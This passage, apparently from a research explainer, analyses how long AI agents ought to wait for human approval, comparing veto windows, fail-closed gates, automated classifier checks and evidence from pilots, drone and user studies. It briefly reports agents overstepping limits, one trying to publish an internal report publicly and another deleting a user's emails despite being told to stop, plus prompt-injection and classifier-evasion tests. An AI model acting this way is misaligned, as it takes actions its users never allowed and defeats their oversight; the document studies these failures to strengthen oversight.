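A five-minute window, like HiveMQ's default, would miss five out of six answers. In the table, each additional percentage point of answers adds about 17 seconds to the average delay, whether it comes from the first five minutes or the second hour. So if it is worth waiting the first five minutes, it is also worth waiting the next five, and so on.

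Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If each minute of delay does the same amount of harm and the chance of a response stays constant, a system that had good reason to ask a person has no reason to stop waiting. A timeout makes sense only if something changes during the wait. For example, each minute of delay may do more harm than the last as more colleagues gather in a meeting room, or an answer may become less likely.

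Holding the shop's block from 2:15 to 9 a.m. costs $190 on average, or 47 cents a minute. If the engineer always answers correctly, her answer is worth $63.50, the expected cost of acting without her. Waiting another minute is therefore worthwhile if the chance that she answers in that minute is above 0.47/63.50, or about 0.7 percent. If she is awake and typically responds within 20 minutes, the chance is over 3 percent, and the system should keep waiting. If she is asleep, the chance is zero, and the system should act at once.

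The longer she is silent, the more likely it is that she is asleep. Suppose she sleeps through half of her night-time messages and answers the rest after a median of 20 minutes. After 20 minutes of silence, the chance that she is asleep has risen from one half to two-thirds. After about 38 minutes it reaches 79 percent, and the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the expected benefit. If she sleeps through 70 percent of messages, the best window is only about 13 minutes. If she sleeps through 80 percent or more, it is best not to wait for her at all. These numbers depend on the invented costs, but whatever the costs, the window should end when an answer in the next minute is too unlikely to justify the delay.

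Real response times look more like this mixture than like the steady exponential curve. Among the email users in Kooti and colleagues' study, the most common reply time was two minutes and the median was 47 minutes, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or over 19 hours. In an exponential distribution, a median of 47 minutes would give a mean of only 68. *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication* (2013) likewise found that individuals' email response times fall into two regimes. People tend to answer quickly or leave a message for a long time. Kooti and colleagues counted only messages that got a reply, between people who already corresponded with each other, so their numbers shouldn't be used directly in an alerting system. But the pattern supports waiting long enough for people who are at their screens to respond, then trying someone else.

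A single window for all requests works badly because response times vary so much. Users of the Electric Elves took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at a workstation, an hour to answer on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If each of these response times is exponentially distributed, as Scerri and colleagues assume, a five-minute window collects 63 percent of answers from workstations, 8 percent from handhelds, and 0.2 percent of decisions about presentations. Their model also explains why the five-minute rule failed only some of the time. The rule did well where the assistant's judgment was about as good as the user's and very badly where the user's was far better.

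They also consider a step that many timeout settings lack, in which the system accepts a small disruption in exchange for more time. An assistant could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes and ask again instead of deciding whether its user would attend. This helps most when the chance of a response is moderate, because extra time makes no difference if the person answers immediately or never answers. At the online shop, the agent could slow logins from the suspicious addresses for an hour before blocking them.

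#### Staffed hours and countdowns

Kooti and colleagues found that messages received at night or at the weekend got slower replies. A team should therefore measure response times separately for the hours when someone is on duty. It can also count only those hours toward the window, so that a 60-minute window that opens at 2:10 a.m. closes at 10 a.m. if the shift starts at 9 a.m. This protects the engineer's chance to object, but it delays the action overnight and accepts all the harm that the delay causes. If that harm is too great, the team should put someone on call or decide in advance that the agent may act alone at night.

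A visible countdown helps someone who has already seen the request. It should start when the waiting period begins, show what action will follow, and be easy to stop. Claude Code's countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds, too late for anyone who needed to look something up. In 1999, LookOut did better by staying on the screen longer in its spoken mode if it detected the user saying "hmmm" or "uh". Current software could likewise extend the wait if the person opens the request or starts to type, since an answer is then more likely.

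#### Leaving time to undo

The window also has to leave time for the review. Suppose an accounting agent proposes a supplier payment at 1 p.m., and the company can cancel it until the bank sends it at 5 p.m. If the window closes at 4:55, the manager has almost four hours to object, but the reviewer has only five minutes to catch a mistake. Closing it at 3 p.m. gives each of them two hours. If the reviewer checks the day's payments only at 4 p.m. and the window closes at 4:30, the bank will send the payment before the reviewer checks it.

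In the cost rule, a late window lowers *r*. With the shop's figures, a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 adds $194 to the expected cost of acting, more than the whole cost of holding. The conflict disappears when the time for undoing starts with the action. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the reviewer has 30 days whether the window lasted five minutes or five hours.

### When there are more requests than anyone can answer

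Suppose agents send one reviewer 40 requests an hour and each takes her two minutes. Even if she does nothing else, she can answer at most 30 an hour, so at least a quarter go unanswered however long the system waits. *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2009) gives the general formula for this share, which is (ρ − 1)/ρ when the load is ρ times capacity and ρ is above one. Here ρ is 40/30, so the share is one quarter.

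A longer window makes this worse. If the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, the queue grows until the oldest ones start to expire. With a five-minute window, about three requests are waiting at any time, and the ones she answers have waited nearly five minutes. With a 60-minute window, about 40 are waiting, and the ones she answers have waited nearly an hour. A quarter of requests expire in both cases, but the longer window delays the approved actions by nearly an hour.

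Queues can build up for a single agent too, so HiveMQ advises matching the timeout to the interval between runs. An agent that runs every ten minutes and waits an hour for each answer can have six open requests about the same machine. The reviewer might then approve the oldest request after the readings it was based on have changed. It would be better if each new request replaced the previous one.

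Delays become long well before requests exceed what reviewers can handle. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building enforceable limits into AI agents, treats requests for human approval as a standard queue. For one reviewer who needs two minutes on average, its formula gives an average wait of 4 minutes at 20 requests an hour, 18 minutes at 27, and 58 minutes at 29. At 29 requests an hour, most five-minute windows would close before the reviewer reached the request, but a manager might think the arrangement works because she still has a couple of minutes free each hour.

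Acting on silence also postpones the reviewer's work without reducing it. In an eight-hour shift, the overloaded reviewer leaves at least 80 requests unanswered. If the system carries out those actions and checking each takes two minutes, she has at least another 2 hours and 40 minutes of work at the end of the day. If she skips these checks, *r* falls towards zero and the case for acting disappears.

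More requests can make oversight worse because of approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes one reviewer who lets a malicious action through after about three hundred routine ones, and another who is asked only five times and reads each request carefully. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments with people. Kooti and colleagues did observe people, and found that those who received more email answered a smaller share of it and wrote shorter replies.

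One remedy for reviewer overload is to send fewer requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and queuing the rest. Making agents wait for reviewers reduces output, but it keeps unreviewed actions from accumulating when reviewers are overloaded.

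### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The cost rule counts only the losses that someone enters into it. A company that sets its own timeouts has good reason to include its own delays but may overlook the harm its mistakes do to other people. One of the Electric Elves postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned from its user, but the rule did not include the nuisance to everyone else.

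Suppose a wrong block at the online shop costs customers $3,000 before anyone can lift it, in addition to the shop's own losses. The expected cost of acting then rises from $63.50 to $213.50, and holding becomes cheaper. Customers may also lose from delay if the attackers get into their accounts, so counting customers' losses can favour either acting or holding. But even a calculation that includes everyone's losses doesn't settle whether the shop may impose a loss on one group of customers to protect another.

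*SARC* proves that no finite penalty can rule out a forbidden action in every case. If an action brings a gain *G* unless it ends in a disaster with penalty *M*, a system that maximises expected value will take it whenever the chance of disaster is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain of $200 and a penalty of $1 million, that threshold is about 1 in 5,000. An agent that takes 100 such actions a day at just under that risk would cause a disaster about once every 50 days on average.

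The company may still gain on average, but few companies could survive a disaster every two months, and nobody can measure such a small risk from ordinary logs. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, five times the limit, would still get through 500 uses without one about 60 percent of the time. *SARC* therefore forbids such actions instead of assigning them a penalty. That seems better for any action that could destroy the only copy of important data or injure someone. It requires judging the worst the action could do, which is usually easier than estimating how often that will happen.

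The rule also assumes that mistakes come one at a time. At the shop's figures, 50 of every 1,000 blocks are wrong. If those 50 are spread over a year, the reviewers catch 45 of them and the total cost is $63,500. If a faulty update makes the agent propose all 50 on the same night, the reviewers catch only 25 before the damage is done, and the total is $257,500. Holding all 1,000 would have cost $190,000. The agent's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the shop could not foresee the higher cost from its average error rate.

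A single fault can also cause both the mistake and the silence. A network failure that makes ordinary traffic look like an attack may also stop the agent's message from reaching the engineer. The system then acts on a bad recommendation that nobody had a chance to reject. A partial safeguard is to act on silence only after the engineer's phone has confirmed delivery, and to stop acting on silence once the number of unanswered requests rises well above normal.

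## How does it compare with fail-safe and fail-closed defaults?

Provisional action by default fails open, whereas the usual advice in computer security is to fail closed and block whatever nobody has approved. Engineers design cars and trains to fail safe, sometimes by having the machine act when the driver doesn't respond. Blocking is often the safest choice when nobody responds, but it sometimes does more harm than acting.

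### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Part of the confusion comes from the term "fail-safe defaults", which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included in a 1975 list of eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They meant that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it, which engineers now call failing closed. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of their list, gives the usual default in computing as "no access".

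Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permitted users to lists of forbidden ones because people are more likely to notice the mistakes. An error in a list of permitted users will likely stop someone from opening a file she has a right to, and she will complain. An error in a list of forbidden users lets the wrong person in, and nobody may notice. The same is true of an agent's requests. If a mail server loses the message to the engineer, an approval gate leaves the work undone, and somebody eventually asks why. With a veto window, the action goes through and the log looks normal.

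They also counted keeping authorised people out of a system as a security violation, so they didn't treat refusal as harmless. But if an attacker can stop the engineer from answering, for instance by flooding her phone with alerts, he can hold up the agent's work under an approval gate, whereas under a veto window he can get a bad action carried out.

Elsewhere in engineering, "fail-safe" describes the outcome. *Dictionary of Information Security* (Slade, 2006) defines it as automatic protection that maintains safety when a system detects a hardware or software failure, and gives the security meaning separately. Cryptosmith's example of a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but not in, shows why the two meanings can conflict. Suppose the door instead had an electric lock that worked the same way from both sides. In a power cut, locking it would protect the stock and unlocking it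 would protect the people, so a designer told to make the door "fail-safe" wouldn't know which to choose.

### A factory line, a car and a train

HiveMQ's documentation includes a sample agent that monitors quality in a factory. When a measurement fails its checks, the agent requests an operator's approval to stop the production line. The operator can approve, refuse, or hold the request and send a technician first. If the operator doesn't respond within ten minutes, the agent treats the request as rejected and the line keeps running.

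This default fails closed, but it may not be fail-safe. Suppose the line makes 20 units a minute and nobody looks at it for seven hours. If the alarm is right, the factory has 8,400 defective units to keep away from customers, whereas stopping for a false alarm would have lost it 8,400 good ones. Stopping also ruins whatever is in the oven on some lines. Still, for a factory that makes brake pads, stopping is probably the safer default.

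The result also depends on how the designer words the request. The agent asks whether it may stop the line, so a rejection on timeout keeps the line running. If it asked whether the line may continue after a failed check, a rejection on timeout would stop the line. Both versions fail closed, so setting the timeout to "reject" doesn't by itself make a system safe.

Cars with automated lane keeping, which steer and control their speed on motorways, have to stop if the driver ignores a request to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the sequence:

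| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning and adds a sound or vibration. It suspends films and other distractions on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but normally may not stop. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, including one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", with hazard lights on, and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
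| After stopping | Stays where it is until someone drives it manually |

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise, a car that stays at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous, so the regulation permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

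The car also checks whether the driver is available before it needs her to respond. It has to treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask her to take over. If she responds by gripping the wheel, the car hands over control only after confirming that she is paying attention. The online shop's agent had no information about whether the engineer was awake when it messaged her, and it would have accepted a tap on "yes" from someone who hadn't read the message.

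A train's driver-vigilance device follows the same logic. It prompts the driver to respond at intervals, and if he doesn't, it applies the brakes.

For both vehicles, the driver's silence is itself the reason to act. A driver who doesn't respond may be unconscious, and a vehicle that needs a driver shouldn't keep moving without one. By contrast, when the engineer doesn't respond, the only reason to block a range of network addresses is still the agent's recommendation, which the engineer was supposed to check.

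The action is also much more predictable in the vehicles. Engineers decide in advance that the vehicle will slow down and stop, and a carmaker has to demonstrate this to the approval authorities. An agent may propose anything its tools allow, and nobody has tested a proposal it composed a minute ago. The vigilance device is therefore a poor precedent for an agent that carries out whatever it last recommended, but a better one for an agent limited to a short list of tested emergency measures, such as temporarily closing a login page.

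### What blocking costs

The most obvious drawback of failing closed is that work stalls. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a "safe default", but adds that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

A second drawback is that software may treat a timeout as a refusal. Cursor's agent needs the user's approval to enter or leave its planning mode, in which it can't edit code. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a post on the company's forum, a user described explicitly asking for planning mode, turning to another task, and returning to a message from the agent saying that the user had rejected planning mode. A reply explained that these approval requests expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another program when that happens, Cursor reports a refusal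 to the agent.

Another forum post, *Switch Timer is useless*, describes the same fault in the other direction. The user had told the agent to start on the plan, but the request to leave planning mode expired. The software then told the agent that the user had rejected the switch and that it must not try again, so the agent was stuck in planning mode and couldn't write the code.

The timer failed closed both times, since it blocked a mode change that nobody had approved. But in the first case blocking the switch was the less cautious result, because the agent skipped the planning the user had asked for and presumably stayed in a mode in which it could edit code. The two users were on versions 3.14.7 and 3.12.17, so the problem persisted after Cursor decided to stop timing out the agent's questions from version 3.10.

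HiveMQ recommends recording this kind of false refusal where regulations or quality standards require a recorded human decision. It advises designers to reject on timeout because this "records a refusal" and so "the record covers the decision either way", although nobody made that decision.

The third drawback is that people switch off checks that get in their way. One workaround offered to the Cursor user was a setting that automatically approves all mode changes. This prevents missed prompts, but it also lets the agent leave planning mode without asking.

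According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Anthropic published these figures to promote an alternative, and some of the sessions may have run in isolated environments where a mistake can do little damage. Even so, a strict default protects fewer people than its designers intended.

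### Asking someone else, or doing less

If the first person doesn't answer, the system can ask another, as AWS recommends. How much this helps depends on why the first person didn't answer. Suppose each of two engineers answers half of all night-time requests in time. If they miss requests independently of each other, at least one of them will answer 75 percent of requests in time.

But suppose a network fault keeps a quarter of the messages from reaching anyone. To answer half of all requests, each engineer must then answer two-thirds of the messages that arrive. Together they answer only about 67 percent of all requests. However many people the team adds, the share can't rise above 75 percent. To do better, the team would need a second way of reaching people, such as a phone call.

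The second person may also know less about the system and approve something she doesn't understand. If she doesn't answer either, the system still needs a timeout default.

Another option is to take the smallest easily reversible step that limits the harm. The car does this when it slows down during the ten seconds before it may begin to stop. The factory could keep its line running but set aside everything made after the failed check. If the alarm was false, a technician could release the goods in the morning, and the factory would have lost only some storage space and a few hours. If the alarm was correct, the factory would have wasted material, but no defective part would have reached a customer.

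This works only if a smaller step exists and the designer has prepared it. An agent can hide a record instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. But a draft doesn't help if the email was meant to warn customers before midnight.

### An automated check in place of the missing answer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a second model, called the classifier, that reviews what the agent is about to do. It became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026, and Anthropic later extended it to other users. The check works in four steps:

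1. The user's own rules apply first. If she has forbidden a command or asked to see it, Claude Code still blocks it or prompts her. Rules that allow commands also remain in force, except those broad enough to permit any code at all, which auto mode sets aside.
2. The classifier reviews most other actions, although some skip it. It aims to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, for example, it receives the current state of the project's files.
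3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To run one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command herself.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. With a veto window, the report would have become public if the user had been away, and deleting it later would not have removed any copies people had already made.

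The two limits in the fourth step catch different problems. If the classifier blocked 5 percent of actions at random, the chance of it blocking a given three consecutive actions would be 1 in 8,000, so three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent is stuck. The agent would reach twenty blocks after about 400 actions, so the higher limit catches long sessions with repeated trouble. Real blocks probably cluster more, because an agent whose first attempt fails is likely to try something similar.

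When Claude Code returns to manual approval, it waits for a person, who may be asleep. In sessions with no user to ask, repeated blocks end the session, according to Arantic, an unofficial documentation site. Auto mode therefore reduces how often an agent needs a person, but it still fails closed when the agent needs one and nobody is there.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier works. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, it blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

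Another test could hardly measure what the classifier added. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack Anthropic's agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded even with the permission checks off. In tests with Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7 percent of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Those attacks were designed to get past it, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

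AWS warns against relying on a language model to classify risk if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could use that content to make the model classify a dangerous action as harmless. It recommends that fixed rules override the model. Auto mode partly follows this advice, since the user's prohibitions apply first and a separate check scans incoming content for hidden instructions. But a model still decides when no fixed rule applies.

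An automated check also can't supply information that only the user has. The classifier may flag deleting a database as dangerous, but if the user wants the agent to work on one of two databases and either choice looks safe, the classifier may be unable to determine which one the user meant. The check is therefore a better substitute for the user's permission than for the user's answer to a question.

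Since January 2026, a second agent, Google's Planning Critic, has reviewed and improved every plan that Jules starts without human approval before Jules writes any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5 percent. Google doesn't give the original rate, but if 20 percent of tasks failed before and the reduction is relative, about 18 percent would fail now. That would be a useful improvement, but most of the failures would remain.

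Google says the critic refines plans but doesn't mention whether it can hold one back until the user returns. If it can't, Jules still proceeds without the user's reply, only with a better plan. The critic would be a stronger safeguard if it could make Jules wait whenever it found two plausible meanings in the user's request.

### Choosing a default

The choice depends on how much harm a delay does, whether someone can undo the action, and who suffers if the action is wrong. A user who sets the timer accepts the risk of losing an hour to her own agent's mistake, but a customer who buys a faulty part never agreed to that risk. The table gives a reasonable starting point for several kinds of action.

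| Cost of delay | Can someone undo the action? | Who bears a mistake | Default if nobody answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | The company or its customers | Wait | Deleting old records |
| A lost night of work | Yes | The user who set the task | Act, then review | Writing draft code from an unanswered plan |
| Small each time, but repeated hundreds of times | Usually | Mostly the user | Use an automated check and ask a person about what it blocks | Routine commands in a coding task |
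| Defective goods accumulate | Yes, with a smaller step | Buyers | Take the smaller step and ask a second person | Setting goods aside after a failed quality check |
| Considerable | No | The company | Ask a second person, then block | Paying a new supplier |
| Immediate danger | The stop, but not a crash | People in and around the vehicle | Move to a tested safe state | Stopping a car whose driver doesn't respond |

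## Do people object in time when the action is wrong?

A veto window stops a wrong action only if the person reads the request, recognises the mistake and says no before the time runs out. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from approval gates, where they have to answer, and even there they miss many mistakes. Only a few small experiments have tested a timed veto.

### What pilots want and what they notice

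In aviation, an approval gate is called *management by consent* and a veto window is called *management by exception*. Researchers surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, most often because they wanted to keep control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little.

The shift makes sense for minor tasks, where a wrong action does little harm. It is more worrying under high workload, because pilots would let the automation act first when they had the least attention to spare for stopping it. It may still be the right choice if nobody would otherwise deal with the task. In the same survey, 78 percent of pilots said automation had surprised them before, and many thought it was too easy or too difficult to override.

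Pilots don't necessarily check an automated action before consenting to it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. In every descent, either the instruction had conflicting goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed.

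The pilots did particularly badly when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

The engineer at the online shop could make the same mistake. She reads that the agent proposes to block a range of addresses, correctly agrees that an attack is under way, and approves without realising that customers also use addresses in that range. A message that included the number of customers who had logged in from that range in the past month would help her, whether she has to approve the block or veto it.

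### Too early or too late

Someone who notices a problem still has to decide whether it justifies stepping in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied this decision for a planned air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They showed four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot a static radar picture and asked them to resolve an incident together. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after it had announced a climb.

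One controller wanted to take direct control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others replied that this would overload whoever had to do it, and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would mix directed and undirected traffic in the same airspace. A general warning wouldn't help much, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group didn't agree on any of these options, and eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

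Dekker and Woods say an air traffic controller deciding when to intervene faces a double bind. If she intervenes early, she has little evidence to justify restricting any aircraft, and she has to restrict many because it isn't clear which ones the problem will affect. If she waits for better evidence, she has less time and must take over as the situation worsens. They also doubt that experience would solve this. Nobody can tell afterward whether an early intervention was necessary, so controllers may gradually wait longer until a near miss frightens them into acting early again.

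A test with six people and a static picture can't show how often controllers would step in too late. But the group had no time limit and still couldn't agree, so the difficulty wasn't just a lack of time.

A veto window solves part of this problem. The system tells the engineer which action is coming and when she has to decide, and she can cancel it without taking over anything else. But she still lacks evidence. At 2:12 she may be unable to tell an attack from a faulty update to the shop's app, and by the time she can, the block is in force. A button that delays the action by ten minutes would suit her better than a yes-or-no choice.

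Dekker and Woods see a similar weakness in alarms that flag exceptions, which are typically set to go off too early or too late. They would rather have the machine report its growing difficulty as it works. The shop's agent could tell the engineer at 1:55 that failed logins were rising, so that she would already know about the problem when it sent its request at 2:10.

An objection must also reach something that can stop the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. She objected while there were still messages to save, but her objection was only another instruction to the agent. A veto button needs to run in software outside the model that the model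 can't override.

### A timed veto in the laboratory

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, came closest to testing a veto window directly. Their 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a schedule. They worked with one of four versions of the software, three people to each:

- The manual version listed the schedule as text.
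- The passive version showed it as a coloured timeline.
- The active version added warnings of busy periods and suggested which attacks to postpone.
- The "super-active" version had the timeline and also armed and fired the weapons automatically. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a box appeared in which the operator could veto it.

Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Sometimes a message announced that a target was no longer on the list, and firing at it after that was a mistake. The quieter session nominally had two such chances for error and the busier one had three, which makes 15 for each group of three people.

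The participants made eight such mistakes, seven of them in the busier session. The manual and super-active groups made more than the other two, but the difference was far from statistically significant. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the same experiment, gives a p-value of 0.878. If the version of the software had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88 percent of the time.

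Cummings and Mitchell nonetheless warn in their summary that the version with the veto had more catastrophic errors, and they conclude that its users showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it. The data don't support this conclusion, because the manual group also made more mistakes and had no automatic firing to trust too much.

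The longer report contains a hint of the opposite. The people with the veto correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that these people understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes. It also suggests that a system should accept objections before the veto window opens, since people may learn that an action is wrong well before the system announces the action.

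With three people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large effect. Suppose one group had made 2 mistakes in 15 chances and another had made 5. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39 percent of the time.

The experiment also had no true approval gate. Operators armed and fired the weapons themselves in every version except the super-active one. The active version, which Cummings and Mitchell treat as the nearest equivalent to management by consent, produced the worst scores in the busier session. But it made suggestions only about the schedule, and people did badly because they kept asking to postpone attacks. So the result doesn't count against requiring approval before a weapon fires.

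Cummings and Mitchell also summarise two earlier experiments with up to four drones. In the first, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) found that an approval gate produced better performance and awareness than manual control or a veto window. In a follow-up, Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. Together, the three experiments give a slight reason to prefer approval, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how many more mistakes a veto window lets through.

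### Sixty seconds

The veto in the drone experiment was fast, but no lives depended on it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had to make similar decisions about real aircraft, and they shot down two from their own side.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base for a missile that homes in on radar, and destroyed it under rules that allowed self-defence. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss to several compounding problems. The battery had 60 seconds to decide whether the target was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to a Times article listed in the AI Incident Database.

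Ten days later, a battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to a US Central Command summary quoted in the AI Incident Database, the battery notified a command centre, which also labelled the aircraft a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The two shoot-downs killed Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

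If three people each have a 10 percent chance of misreading a radar track and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their equipment misreads the same aircraft in the same way, all three may be wrong once in 10. For the same reason, a second engineer who reads the same message from the agent adds less protection than one who looks at the server logs herself.

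Patriot crews also had little to do for long periods, then suddenly had a great deal to do. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare them with air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who wait for an event that demands a quick and precise response. People find it hard to stay alert for rare events. An on-call engineer has the same problem, because she may see weeks of correct proposals before one she needs to stop.

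The AI Incident Database titles its entry on the F/A-18 as a death "upon approval to fire", which suggests that someone approved the shot. It would therefore be wrong to cite these deaths as a failure of acting when no one objects. Commanders may still have worried about the automation. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, they afterwards barred crews from leaving launchers in fully automatic mode. In its introduction to a report by the army psychologist John Hawley, the think tank CNAS (2017) blames a complex mix of human and machine failures.

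Holding fire wasn't safe either, since a real missile could have killed the crew. When a person has a minute to decide and both answers may be fatal, asking her adds little, whether the default is to act or to wait. A more reliable way to identify friendly aircraft beforehand would have helped.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Users of coding agents usually have more time, but they also have many more requests to check. Anthropic measured how well 1,053 paid testers check these requests, and it had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product.

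The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. From Anthropic's figures one can work out how often the two agreed:

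| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, and about 15 percent of the commands that it blocked. Having a person check each command as well would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but they are no evidence that people are good at catching what the classifier misses.

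The exact numbers are open to doubt. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, the kind its classifier is supposed to block. It also didn't publish how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The gap between 14 and 89 percent is probably too wide for these problems to reverse, but developers protecting their own work might well refuse more than 14 percent.

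Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This fits the approval fatigue that others have described and is one of the few measurements of it with AI agents. However, part of the drop could be because people who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner and so make up more of the late group.

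In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect such findings with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises and knows about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. The paper also points to developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful description of what it will do. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but its argument applies especially to a veto window, where the person can go for weeks without answering anything.

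Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use, but this doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the commands were fine. Users reject 39 percent of plans, perhaps because they can see from a plan what they will get, and correcting it early saves them trouble later, whereas a shell command may mean little to them even if they read it.

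### Actions that go further than the user asked

Yan studied a different kind of mistake, in which an agent does something its user never asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a fictional day of emails, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

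In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40 percent) and refused the rest. They approved 94 percent of the required actions, so they weren't refusing at random.

It would be tempting to conclude that lay users are far better at this than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Anthropic | Yan, group that approved every action |
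|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Wrong requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What made them wrong | Clear danger | Going beyond the task, sometimes helpfully |
| What people saw | A command | A description in plain language |
| Wrong requests approved | 86 percent | 40 percent |

People have reason to keep checking when more than a third of the requests are wrong, and 18 requests are hardly enough to tire anyone. But approving an overreaching action isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while only 7 let it announce publicly that they were away.

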